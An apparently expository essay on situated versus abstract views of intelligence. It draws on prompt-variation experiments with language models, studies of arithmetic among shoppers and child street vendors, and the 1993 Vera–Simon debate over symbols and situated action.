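# Situated Cognition and Language Models: Does Intelligence Depend on Context?

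## Two views of intelligence and how a language model could test them

Situated cognition is the view that activity, tools, people and setting shape how we know and think, and that some of these surroundings may even be part of the thinking. It developed in the 1980s in response to the older, still influential abstract view, which holds that intelligence is a general capacity to reason over stored knowledge and that scientists could define and measure it without mentioning any particular setting. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, provide new evidence because researchers can place exactly the same system in different circumstances and compare the results.

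Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran such a comparison on a question that had been circulating online. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no other text, and the model recommended walking every time. Jo then gave it the role of an expert adviser and told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. These instructions contained no new facts about the car, but the model now recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs.

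One reading of the difference is that the model had the relevant knowledge all along and the bare question failed to bring it out. Another is that the ability to answer belonged to the model and the instructions together, so there is no fact about what the model could "really" do without them. Jo's study is a pilot that used one question and one model, which newer models have since replaced. A larger study would make the numbers more reliable, but it would not show which reading is correct.

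### The abstract view and the situated view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes the classical, computational form of the abstract view. The senses turn a stimulus into symbols, and rules transform the symbols step by step into a sentence, a perception or the solution to a logic problem, all inside the nervous system. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put this view most boldly when they claimed that a physical symbol system has everything general intelligence requires (quoted in Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). But the abstract view does not depend on symbols. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and efficiently, with methods that a person can easily adapt to other problems, so a long list of separate skills would not qualify.

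Situated theorists start from cases where people rely on their surroundings to solve a problem. The same encyclopedia entry describes an experiment in which children were better at finding a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces than when they could only look at them. No one person can navigate a large navy ship, so a crew divides the job among specialists. A defender of the abstract view would say that the pie pieces and the crew help an ability that exists apart from them. A situated theorist doubts that removing them reveals the ability in pure form, because what remains may just be a different and weaker system.

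In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find a closely related split among AI researchers. Intelligence realists hold that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can in principle rank systems by how well they approximate it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula, which gives an agent a single score across all environments, is a realist definition. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that many kinds of intelligence exist with no common scale, and that context is "constitutive, not merely obscuring".

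Realists and pluralists disagree about how to describe the way desert ants navigate. An ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. Realists say that ants and forest animals solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists say that human observers impose the description "path planning" from outside. More data about ants would do little to change either view. Oldenburg and her co-authors admit that pluralism also has a problem: if every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, then so does every species that has survived, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

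Realism fits well with the abstract view and pluralism with the situated one, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone could believe in several separate intelligences that all sit inside the head, which is pluralism without any situated element. Oldenburg and colleagues also allow for mixtures, such as a researcher who believes in one universal process but tests each field separately because no universal measure is yet workable. A public quarrel in December 2025 shows how the positions can be combined. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, ties intelligence to making predictive models of reality, which a single mind could do on its own, but he objected to the word "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that Demis Hassabis,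 who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

The two camps also draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When larger models improve across many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, and pluralists see better statistical pattern matching on tests that people designed. When a model fails at planning, realists look for a missing component that engineers can add, while pluralists suspect a basic mismatch between statistical learning and embodied thought. Oldenburg and colleagues compare this to Thomas Kuhn's account of rival scientific paradigms. The comparison seems right for some of their examples but too strong for others. For instance, part of the dispute over abilities that appear suddenly in larger models is whether pass-or-fail scoring creates the jump, which researchers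 can check by scoring the same answers on a finer scale.

### What a language model is

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight, which training adjusts. A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann note that one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, which is why Jo asked the same question twenty times.

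Inside the network, a mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers that represent each token based on the other tokens. The numbers for "bat" may begin by encoding features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A language model is therefore built to be sensitive to context, down to the single word, and supporters of the abstract view have no reason to deny this.

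In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide training into two stages. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations and answers that people have ranked turns it into an assistant. Developers also train many models to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. The training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what it can do.

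A language model's weights store what it learned in training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Everything specific to the occasion reaches the model through its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. This separation makes language models useful for testing the two views. Hearing the car-wash question once slightly changes a person as a test subject, but a model can be asked it again with exactly the same weights and an empty context window. A reliable difference between two conditions must therefore come from something other than the weights. This control depends on the provider not changing the model. Jo ran one condition about six days after the others and could not rule out small changes to the service in between.

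Most products add more than a prompt to a model's weights. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) records a broad usage in which the harness is "everything that is not the model". *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software-writing agents, treats performance as the result of the base model and the harness together, and Anthropic likewise says in its engineering guidance that a test of an agent is a test of both. Lin (2026) makes the point in *Six misconceptions about large language models*: "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not." A claim about "the same model" can thus refer to the same weights or to the same working product, and the two views differ over which one's intelligence is in question.

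### Framing, information and perspective

"Context" covers several things that an experiment can change separately. Framing is how a task is worded, formatted and filled with content while its formal structure stays the same. Information access is which facts, documents, tools and feedback a system can reach while it works. Perspective is the standpoint from which the system answers, including who it takes itself to be and where, when and for whom it takes itself to be answering. Jo's conditions separate these three fairly well.

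| Added to the car-wash question | Main change | Runs recommending "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | Perspective | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and her car | Information | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus the four-step layout | Framing | 17 of 20 |
| Role, layout and facts | Framing and information | 19 of 20 |

The role delayed the answers without improving them. The facts included that the car was parked in the user's driveway and that she was at home. These were enough to determine the right answer, but the model still usually told her to walk. The layout had a much larger effect, and the gap between 17 and 6 is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001).

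The layout does more than frame the problem, however, because it also makes the model write intermediate text, which stays in the context window and affects every later token. The line headed "task" was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs and about the person in the three failures. The layout's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, found that the layout scored 100% in isolation but between 0 and 30% inside a long commercial prompt full of other instructions.

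### Performance and competence

Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Cognitive scientists generalised this to a distinction between competence, a system's underlying capacity, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. A system can fail because it lacks the competence or because something interferes with its performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, the division of text into tokens, context length and limits on output among the things that can make a model fail at something it is able to do. A base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format but still assign the higher probability to the right completion. Success can also mislead, as Millière and Buckner point out, because a model may have seen the test items in training or may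 rely on a surface pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers.

After each wrong answer about the car wash, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model with the bare prompt corrected itself in 95% of cases. These corrections could suggest that the original error was a failure of performance, but Jo concedes that the follow-up question reveals much of the answer.

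Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They used 1,145 impossible requests, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that invited a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. This result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept the items that made models fail. When they asked four models about the underlying fact again without the misleading task, over 90% of the retested answers became correct. They concluded that the fault lies in "elicitation, not competence".

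The experiment does not fully support this. The researchers retested only the items where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. For Claude Opus 4.6, these made up 13.2% of all items. On another 41.1%, it went straight into the calculation without raising any problem, and it remains unclear whether it had the relevant knowledge in those cases.

Jiang and Zhai (2026) test competence more strictly in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their problems describe a line of people through statements about neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob") and ask about the two people at the ends. Each problem comes in two equivalent wordings, and a model is competent only if it answers both correctly at every length of line. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right and U the share with exactly one right. Average accuracy is then R + U/2. On lines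 of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1%, but R was only 56.8%. U was 32.7%, so for almost a third of the problems, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording.

The distinction between performance and competence is useful, but it favors the abstract view because it assumes that a model has abilities apart from the obstacles in a particular situation. Abstract theorists accept this assumption, but those who hold the strongest situated view reject it. They would count Jo's bare prompt as one more situation, which shows what the model is like as much as any other does.

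### Three situated claims

"Thinking depends on context" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. The names below are for convenience and do not belong to any school of thought.

The *dependence claim* is that a system's performance varies with wording, available information and assigned point of view. By itself, this claim is nearly trivial. A calculator's output also depends on which keys someone presses, and that doesn't show that arithmetic is situated. The size and pattern of the variation can be informative, but only as evidence for a further claim.

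The *organisation claim* holds that a system learns and keeps its abilities in a form tied to particular contexts, so they transfer poorly to unfamiliar ones. The anthropologist Jean Lave's studies of everyday arithmetic made the claim well known as it applies to people. A skill that works in a familiar form but fails in an unfamiliar one would support the claim, provided the logic is identical and all the necessary information is present. Evidence against it would include training in one form that improved performance equally in others, or a gap that closed once the model had room to reason, which would mean the skill was general but took extra reasoning to apply.

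Jiang and Zhai provide some of each. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left of" and "right of" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9% on the same underlying problems. With invented words for directions, accuracy on the reworded versions was 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained how the words related. But with invented words for comparisons, one model's accuracy was still 87.1%. Fine-tuning on worked answers carried over little to problems held out of training, while reinforcement learning carried over better. Reasoning at high effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 77.1% to 99.9% across lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate set with 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the equivalent one. That set also presented the problems differently, so length alone may not explain the drop.

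The strongest claim, the *constitution claim*, holds that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its environment, and that no context-free quantity underlies it. If so, a single score assigned to the model alone, based on a few settings, should predict little about how the model performs with different tools, wordings and tasks. If the score did predict that performance, it would be evidence against the claim.

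Isolated reversals are easy to find. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3.5-27B by 93.1% to 81.4% with "in front of" but lost by 70.9% to 86.2% with "left of". A realist can answer that all measurements are noisy and that results should be averaged over many wordings. Wu and colleagues do something similar by fitting a standard statistical model that gives each language model a single ability θ and each item a difficulty β, with the probability of success equal to 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). The resulting ranking agrees closely with the raw scores, but this is no evidence that a single ability exists, because a statistical model of this form ranks systems by their raw totals whenever they all answer the same items. Testing for a single ability would require estimating θ in one kind of setting and using it to predict results in another.

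Prediction cannot fully settle whether context is part of intelligence, because something can be indispensable to a process without being part of it. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, their entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrate this with a car. The motor is part of what makes it a car, whereas fuel only makes it run. Defenders of the extended mind propose a test of function for whether something outside the head is part of the mind. By this test, a notebook is part of a forgetful man's memory if it does for him what a brain process does for others, and if he can reliably reach it, readily use it and trust its contents. Critics reply that this mistakes a cause for a constituent. Newen and Gallagher think the difference matters little to working cognitive scientists and is important mainly to philosophy. An experiment on a language model can weaken the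 constitution claim by finding a score that predicts performance well across contexts, but failing to find one would leave open whether context is part of intelligence or only affects it.

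## Arithmetic in markets, kitchens and classrooms

Much of the original evidence for situated cognition comes from studies of people doing arithmetic. Around 1980 the anthropologist Jean Lave, then at the University of California, Irvine, set up the Adult Math Project to study how people use arithmetic in daily life. *Psychologie et anthropologie* (1999), a French translation of the opening of her book *Cognition in Practice*, describes how her team observed 35 adults as they shopped, cooked or managed household money, and also gave them tests.

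Lave describes a man in a Weight Watchers class who had to serve three-quarters of the two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese his programme allowed. He muttered that he had taken calculus in college, paused, and then announced that he had worked out what to do. He filled a measuring cup two-thirds full, tipped the cheese onto a cutting board, patted it into a circle, marked a cross on it and removed one quarter, leaving the three-quarters he needed.

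On paper, 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so the dieter could have measured half a cup, but he never worked that out. He took away a quarter of two-thirds, which is one-sixth, and 2/3 − 1/6 also leaves a half. Brown, Collins and Duguid (1989) quote the episode in *Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* and argue that he relied on his surroundings for part of the thinking. But he also had to know that three-quarters of something is what remains after you take away a quarter, which is true of cloth and money as well as cheese. On this reading, the kitchen only saved him from multiplying fractions. His method would have failed with a liquid such as milk, and it didn't give him a number to write on a shopping list.

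### Shoppers in California

For Lave's supermarket study, Michael Murtaugh, a graduate student on the project, interviewed and observed 25 experienced grocery shoppers in Orange County, whose schooling ranged from eighth grade to a master's degree. Lave's *Arithmetic Procedures In Everyday Situations* (1982) reports that they averaged 59% on a written arithmetic test but made no errors in the supermarket, even though some of the test problems used the same arithmetic as problems they had solved there. Her *Introduction* (1985) to a symposium on everyday problem-solving gives a slightly lower supermarket score, with 98% of the calculations behind 65 purchases correct.

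These figures count final answers. One shopper compared three pounds of spaghetti for $1.79 with what she took to be one pound for 59 cents, and concluded that the big bag saved nothing. Then she noticed that the small packet held only 12 ounces, so it cost about 79 cents a pound, and she changed her mind. Lave attributes the shoppers' accuracy to this kind of correction, which is easy when the problem, the answer and the means of checking are all on the same shelf.

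Shoppers also choose their own problems. In a partial analysis, 13 people bought 450 items and used arithmetic for 79 of them, usually after narrowing the choice to two products. They could drop an awkward comparison, whereas a person taking a test loses marks for skipping a question. A defender of the abstract view can therefore say that the 98% and 59% scores come from different sets of problems, but a situated theorist can reply that everyday arithmetic is mostly choosing and reshaping problems. For example, one woman decided how many apples to buy by considering the three or four left at home, her four children's snacks over three days and the space in her refrigerator. Lave counted 9, 13 and 21 as possible answers.

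People with more schooling scored higher on tests, but schooling was unrelated to how often they calculated in the supermarket. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1983 that schooling was also unrelated to accuracy there, but this means little because nearly every answer was right, leaving little variation to explain. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2008), in *School mathematics and its everyday other*, re-examined four of Lave's case studies and questioned whether they show two different kinds of mathematics. The spaghetti example gives their doubt some support, because the shopper divided $1.79 by three and rounded the result, which a teacher would recognise as arithmetic.

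### Street vendors in Brazil and India

In *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985, usually cited as Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann) studied five Brazilian street vendors with an average age of 11. The researchers went to the market as customers, bought unusual quantities of fruit and vegetables, and later gave the same children school-style problems with the same arithmetic. According to Lave, the vendors were right 99% of the time in the market and 74% on the tests. They did clearly worse on the tests but still solved most of the problems, and the study included only five children.

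In 2025 Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. They tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. All of them had attended school, and most still did. For comparison, the researchers tested 471 children from Delhi schools near the markets who had no experience of selling.

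Researchers posing as customers bought odd amounts of two goods. A typical order was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out the total, 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and then give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got each sale right by their second try. But on a standard school test, only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Reading such problems aloud did not help. Just 3% solved a new division problem that way.

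The Delhi results show both groups. The school children sold plastic goods for plastic money in a pretend market.

| Task in Delhi | Working children | School children | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend | 96–99% | 51–69% | Allowed |
| Later sales, with a four-minute limit for school children | 85% | 10% | Not allowed for school children |
| Five imaginary sales, average | 76% | 96% | Allowed |
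| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% | Allowed |
| Written division | 15% | 56% | Allowed |
| Spoken subtraction and division | 45% | 59% | Allowed |
| Story problem about shopping | 36% | 1% | Not allowed |

The story problem combined a school format with market content so that it would be familiar to everyone. Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market, where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the children had to work out how much money he had left (137 rupees). After a second try and a hint about breaking the problem down and rounding, 50% of working children and 5% of school children solved it.

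Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. The odd quantities made it unlikely that the vendors had memorised the totals, and about half of the Kolkata children also solved problems about imaginary sales with different goods and prices. In Delhi, only 2% of the vendors had help from others at the stall, and one child used a calculator. To test whether the vendors did well because money was at stake, they offered a random half of the Delhi children 10 rupees for each correct answer. The payment made no detectable difference. Gifts for correct answers did not help the school children either. Encouraging the vendors, or starting with market problems, somewhat lowered their reported stress but did not improve their subtraction.

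The two groups calculated differently. Vendors often broke a sum into easier parts, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 + 43. Many schoolchildren solved 24 × 8 by writing out eight 24s and adding them, or by making tally marks. Vendors moved towards the school's methods when problems were less familiar. For an imaginary sale of their own goods, 4% used pen and paper, but 58% did for sums with no concrete context. The researchers' main explanation is that abstract problems lead vendors to use school procedures they have never mastered. If so, treating the sums as sales might have helped, but a hint to do that had no effect on their accuracy. In the car-wash experiment, by contrast, a new layout in the prompt was usually enough to produce the right answer.

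The results are more mixed than the study's title suggests. The contrast was most striking on the story problem, but that problem had to be solved without paper, and 96% of school children in the earlier round had used paper on the written test. When both groups could write, the school children beat the vendors on imaginary sales by 96% to 76%. So school arithmetic did carry over to questions about vegetables and prices, but it failed when the children had to work quickly in their heads. They also did badly in the first pretend market, where they had paper and unlimited time, though the researchers could not rule out that the game had distracted them. A situated theorist might count these results as support, since the school children relied on paper much as the dieter relied on his cutting board.

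The division scores are also weak evidence about transfer, the use of a skill in a different setting from the one where it was learned. A sale takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, so a vendor may never practise long division. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because vendors need it to give change. Even so, the researchers accepted market prices rounded to a nearby rupee or multiple of five, as is customary in Indian markets, while a written subtraction must be exact.

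One experiment in the study isolates framing better than the main comparison does. The researchers set spoken addition and multiplication problems with matched numbers, some bare and some about concrete things. Vendors got 72% of the concrete problems and 64% of the bare ones right, while school children got 73% and 78%. Each group did better with the form in which it had learned, as the organisation claim predicts. But the differences are 8 and 5 percentage points, so framing alone can explain only a small part of the gap between the stall and the school test.

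### Knowledge as a tool

Brown and colleagues wrote long before the Indian study and could draw on Lave's work and similar research. They compared knowledge to a set of tools. A person can own an old pocket knife with a device for removing stones from horses' hooves, and know what the device is for, without knowing how to use it on a limping horse. Students can likewise learn a formula and be unable to apply it. People in different trades also use the same tool differently, as carpenters and cabinet makers do with chisels, and physicists and engineers do with mathematical formulae.

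They also compared knowledge with language. Linguists and philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexical, because nobody can tell what they refer to without knowing the situation in which someone uses them. Brown and his co-authors held that all words are partly indexical and that all knowledge resembles language in this respect. As evidence they cited research on vocabulary. Children who learned words from dictionary definitions wrote sentences like "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup", while people who learn words through ordinary conversation and reading pick up about 5,000 a year.

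The soup sentence shows that a definition can leave out much of what a speaker needs to know, but not that people who have mastered a word still depend on the situations where they learned it. Generalizing from "here" to all knowledge is also a large step, since "here" changes its reference from room to room and "seven times eight" does not. Brown and his co-authors called their paper deliberately speculative.

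They also concluded that knowledge is partly in the mind and partly in the world, which comes close to the constitution claim. Failures of transfer cannot establish that conclusion. If a child can do arithmetic at a market stall but not in the classroom, the skill might be shared between the child and the stall, or it might be entirely in the child's head in a form that the child can use only at the stall.

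### The four claims and Greeno's reply

In *Situated Learning and Education* (1996), the psychologists John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon attributed four claims to the situated learning movement: action is grounded in the concrete situation where it occurs, knowledge does not transfer between tasks, abstract training is of little use, and instruction must take place in complex social environments. Simon, who also defended symbolic theories of the mind, thought the movement had used some well-known findings and ignored others. *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education* gives a longer version of the critique.

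The three agreed that action depends on the situation but denied that all knowledge is therefore tied to one situation. Divers who learn something on land have trouble remembering it under water, but they still remember some of it, and people who can read can do so almost anywhere. They also pointed out that the studies of shoppers and street vendors show at most that skills practised in everyday life fail to carry over to school, not that shoppers cannot use what they learned in class. The Indian study later tested whether school learning carries over to everyday life, and the school children's 96% on imaginary sales suggests that the caution was justified.

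They described experiments in which the amount of transfer varied widely. In one, people were asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army among several roads. Many more of these readers succeeded when the experimenter suggested using the story, because they had the relevant knowledge but had not noticed that it applied. In another experiment, people who had learned one text editor learned the next one faster, and the number of procedures the two editors shared predicted how much time they saved.

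The evidence for abstract training included a study of beginners learning to tell the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that usually takes years of practice. Twenty minutes of abstract instruction brought them to the level of experienced workers. In a much older experiment, two groups of children threw darts at a target under water, and one group had heard an explanation of how water bends light. The groups did equally well when the target was 12 inches deep, but the group that had heard the explanation did much better when the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches. Anderson and colleagues also cited numerous experiments in which combining abstract instruction with concrete examples worked better than either alone.

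On social settings, they argued that an accountant has to learn to deal with clients but can study the tax code without a client present. They also cited a National Research Council review that found relatively few studies showing an advantage for cooperative over individual learning.

James Greeno, a psychologist of learning at Stanford, replied in 1997 in *On claims that answer the wrong questions*. According to the Mathematical Association of America's *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, he objected less to the evidence than to the four claims, which he said were not those of situated cognition. Earlier writings support his point. Lave said in 1982 that her position was not one of "extreme situational specificity", because activities in different settings overlap and people use the same knowledge in many of them. Clancey's *A Tutorial on Situated Learning* (1995) presented every idea and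 action as a generalisation that people adapt to their current surroundings.

But the critics had not entirely invented the claims. Brown and colleagues had written that learning methods embedded in authentic situations are "not merely useful; they are essential", which is close to the claim about abstract training. Still, in their own example of good teaching, a class starts with coin problems, such as making 82 cents from nickels and pennies, then invents stories about multiplication, and ends with an abstraction, the standard written method. They objected to teaching the method before students had a use for it, and experiments on whether abstract instruction works at all do not quite answer that objection.

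In 2000 Greeno and his three critics published a joint statement, *Perspectives on Learning, Thinking, and Activity*. They agreed that individual and social perspectives both matter, that researchers should pursue both, and that educational reforms need rigorous testing. On transfer, they also agreed that "Learning can be general, and abstractions can be efficacious, but they sometimes aren't". Neither side now defended a general rule that knowledge does or does not transfer.

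The remaining disagreement was over whether thinking takes place in individuals, as cognitive researchers hold, or in systems that include individuals, as situated researchers hold. In the statement's example of an orchestra, a cognitive researcher sees solo practice and rehearsal as two contexts in which a musician acquires different skills, whereas a situated researcher sees them as parts of one socially organised practice. Both can accept the same facts about how well the musician plays, so results about transfer are relevant to the organisation claim but mostly not to the constitution claim.

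### Teaching for transfer

Other studies of children suggest that transfer depends partly on teaching. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, a study of Brazilian children who sold sweets, found that sellers who had been to school used limited parts of their school mathematics at work. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in Delhi in which preschool games produced a lasting improvement in children's intuitive sense of mathematics but did not raise their first-grade mathematics scores. In two later trials, games that alternated between intuitive and symbolic material led to lasting gains in both. The organisation claim thus seems to describe how many people have learned arithmetic, but not every way of learning it.

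None of these studies fully separates the effect of a child's current setting from the effect of the child's history. The Indian researchers could not randomly assign children to work in a market, and the Delhi school children in the 2017 round had completed about one more grade on average than the vendors. Rewording arithmetic problems for a language model comes closer to separating the two, because the model's training is the same for every version of a problem.

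## The 1993 dispute over symbols and situated action

Three years before Herbert Simon and two colleagues criticised situated learning, he argued with some of the same opponents about what thinking consists of. This question was more basic than the later one about schooling, which was whether people can use in one place what they learned in another. Several researchers had claimed that people, and some robots and programs, can act intelligently without consulting inner symbols or plans, because they respond directly to their surroundings. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that these people and machines were using symbols all along.

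The journal *Cognitive Science* published Vera and Simon's article in January 1993 with responses from James Greeno and Joyce Moore, Philip Agre, Lucy Suchman and William Clancey. "Situated action" covered a loose family of views, and Vera and Simon admitted that no single list of claims would fit everyone in it. They argued against what they took to be the common theme, a denial that symbols are central to intelligence.

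### What counts as a symbol

For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that a system can use in two ways. The system can compare it with another pattern and behave differently depending on whether it treats the two as alike. It can also use the pattern to designate an object, which means getting access to the object in order to affect it or be affected by it. The object may be another symbol, a pattern of sensations or a movement. The sight of a cat, for example, may create a symbol in memory that stands for the animal and leads to whatever the system has stored about cats. "The memory is an indexed encyclopedia", they wrote. It doesn't matter what the pattern is physically made of.

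A physical symbol system can store symbols in memory and combine them into larger structures. It can also turn sensations into symbols and symbols into movements. The physical symbol system hypothesis, which Simon had developed with Allen Newell, holds that these abilities are necessary and sufficient for intelligent behaviour.

The simplest process of this kind is a production, a rule that links a condition to an action. Vera and Simon give the example "If the road curves to the left—turn to the left." Their opponents had emphasized cases in which people act without thinking about their tools. An experienced driver follows the road without thinking about the steering wheel, and a blind person who is used to a cane notices the kerb and not the cane. Vera and Simon answered that such cases show what people are conscious of, but not whether symbols are involved. Slezak (1994), in *Situated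 Cognition*, makes the same point about the dieter who cut up his cottage cheese. The man did not consciously multiply fractions, but the underlying processes could still have been symbolic.

### The photocopier and the penguin

Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she studied people using a photocopier. Its designers had meant it to be intelligent and interactive, and had assumed that people act by carrying out plans. She analysed the exchanges between users and machine much as other researchers analyse conversations, and found that the machine was insensitive to each user's particular circumstances. She blamed cognitive science for replacing actions with plans, and situations with representations of them.

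Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* illustrates situated action with the example of canoeing. A canoeist may plan a route through a set of rapids, but in the water she abandons the plan and relies on her skills. Suchman argues that plans help people prepare for an action and explain it afterwards, but do not produce it.

Vera and Simon thought that no experienced canoeist would agree with Suchman. In their view, a good plan for rapids is a broad path along the main currents, with ways to return to it after a deviation, and is meant to make emergencies rare. A chess master likewise looks many moves ahead only to choose the next one, and thinks again after the opponent replies. They called such a plan a strategy, because each step depends on the situation at the time. This account of planning is sensible, but it makes Suchman's position easier to reject, since a canoeist who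 improvises with practised skills would also count as following a strategy.

In 1987, Agre and David Chapman described Pengi, a program that played the arcade game Pengo. In the game, bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin kills them by kicking blocks at them. Each kick changes the maze. Pengi had no stored map and made no plans. It had rules such as "When you are being chased, run away", and it represented things by their current relation to the penguin, such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" or "the-block-I'm-pushing". Different bees could fit the same description at different moments, so Agre and Chapman denied that Pengi used symbols in the traditional sense, in which a symbol is tied to a particular object.

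Vera and Simon replied that "she" and "that block" also refer to different things on different occasions, yet nobody concludes that ordinary language is not symbolic. Brown and his co-authors had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from words such as "here", which they took as a sign that all knowledge depends on situations. The two arguments are compatible, because a word can be a symbol even if what it refers to depends on the situation. Pengi is therefore poor evidence against symbols, but it is still a good example of how little a program needs to store when the relevant facts are on the screen.

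### Simon's ant and the Tower of Hanoi

In 1969 Simon had described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant has no complicated plan. It deals with each obstacle as it reaches it, so its winding path reflects the complexity of the beach. Simon suggested that human thinking might also be fairly simple, with much of the complexity of our behaviour coming from the environment.

Both sides used Simon's example of the ant to support their views. Agre and Chapman cited it to suggest that a player's apparent purposefulness might result from simple strategies in a complex world. Vera and Simon quoted Simon's conclusion as proof that the symbolic tradition had never ignored the environment. They also thought the ant had limits as a model. A chimpanzee carried to hidden food by a roundabout route later takes the most direct way back to it, which seems to require a lasting representation of the area.

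Their most careful demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by planning. To move the whole stack, it first has to move everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, which requires first moving a still smaller stack, and so on. The program keeps its unfinished goals in memory and never needs to check the disks' positions, so it fails if someone secretly moves a disk.

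A second program keeps no list. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if the rules allow. If they don't, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the other peg, repeating this until it finds a legal move. After each move, it checks the pegs again and starts over. With three disks, the middle disk blocks the largest and the smallest blocks the middle one, so the smallest moves first. This program can recover from interference or resume a half-finished puzzle because the positions of the disks give it all the information it needs.

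Supporters of situated action had never set out formal criteria for it, so Vera and Simon proposed their own. A situated system should keep no plan or elaborate set of goals in memory, and its rules should respond to the outside situation rather than to an internal model of it. They argued that the second program seems to meet these criteria and is still plainly symbolic. They also reported that people new to the puzzle often use something like the second method and move towards the first as they improve. In this puzzle, at least, skilled people plan more than beginners, the opposite of what the examples of the driver and the cane might suggest.

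Vera and Simon also saw symbols in the mobile robots of Rodney Brooks, which wandered around an office with no central model of it. Separate layers of control turned sonar readings directly into movements. For example, a robot could add up the readings as if they were forces and turn away from the combined force. Brooks presented this as intelligence without representation. Vera and Simon argued that the readings were symbols that led to other symbols for movement, and that a nerve impulse could be a symbol too.

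### The replies

Agre (1993), in *The Symbolic Worldview*, accused them of defending a vague outlook rather than a definite theory. Michael Dawson's LibreTexts chapter *Symbols and Situations* quotes Agre's complaint that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". Greeno and Moore (1993), in *Situativity and Symbols*, made a narrower objection. As Slezak reads them, they accepted that people have internal representations but denied that these resemble the symbols people use to communicate, such as words and diagrams.

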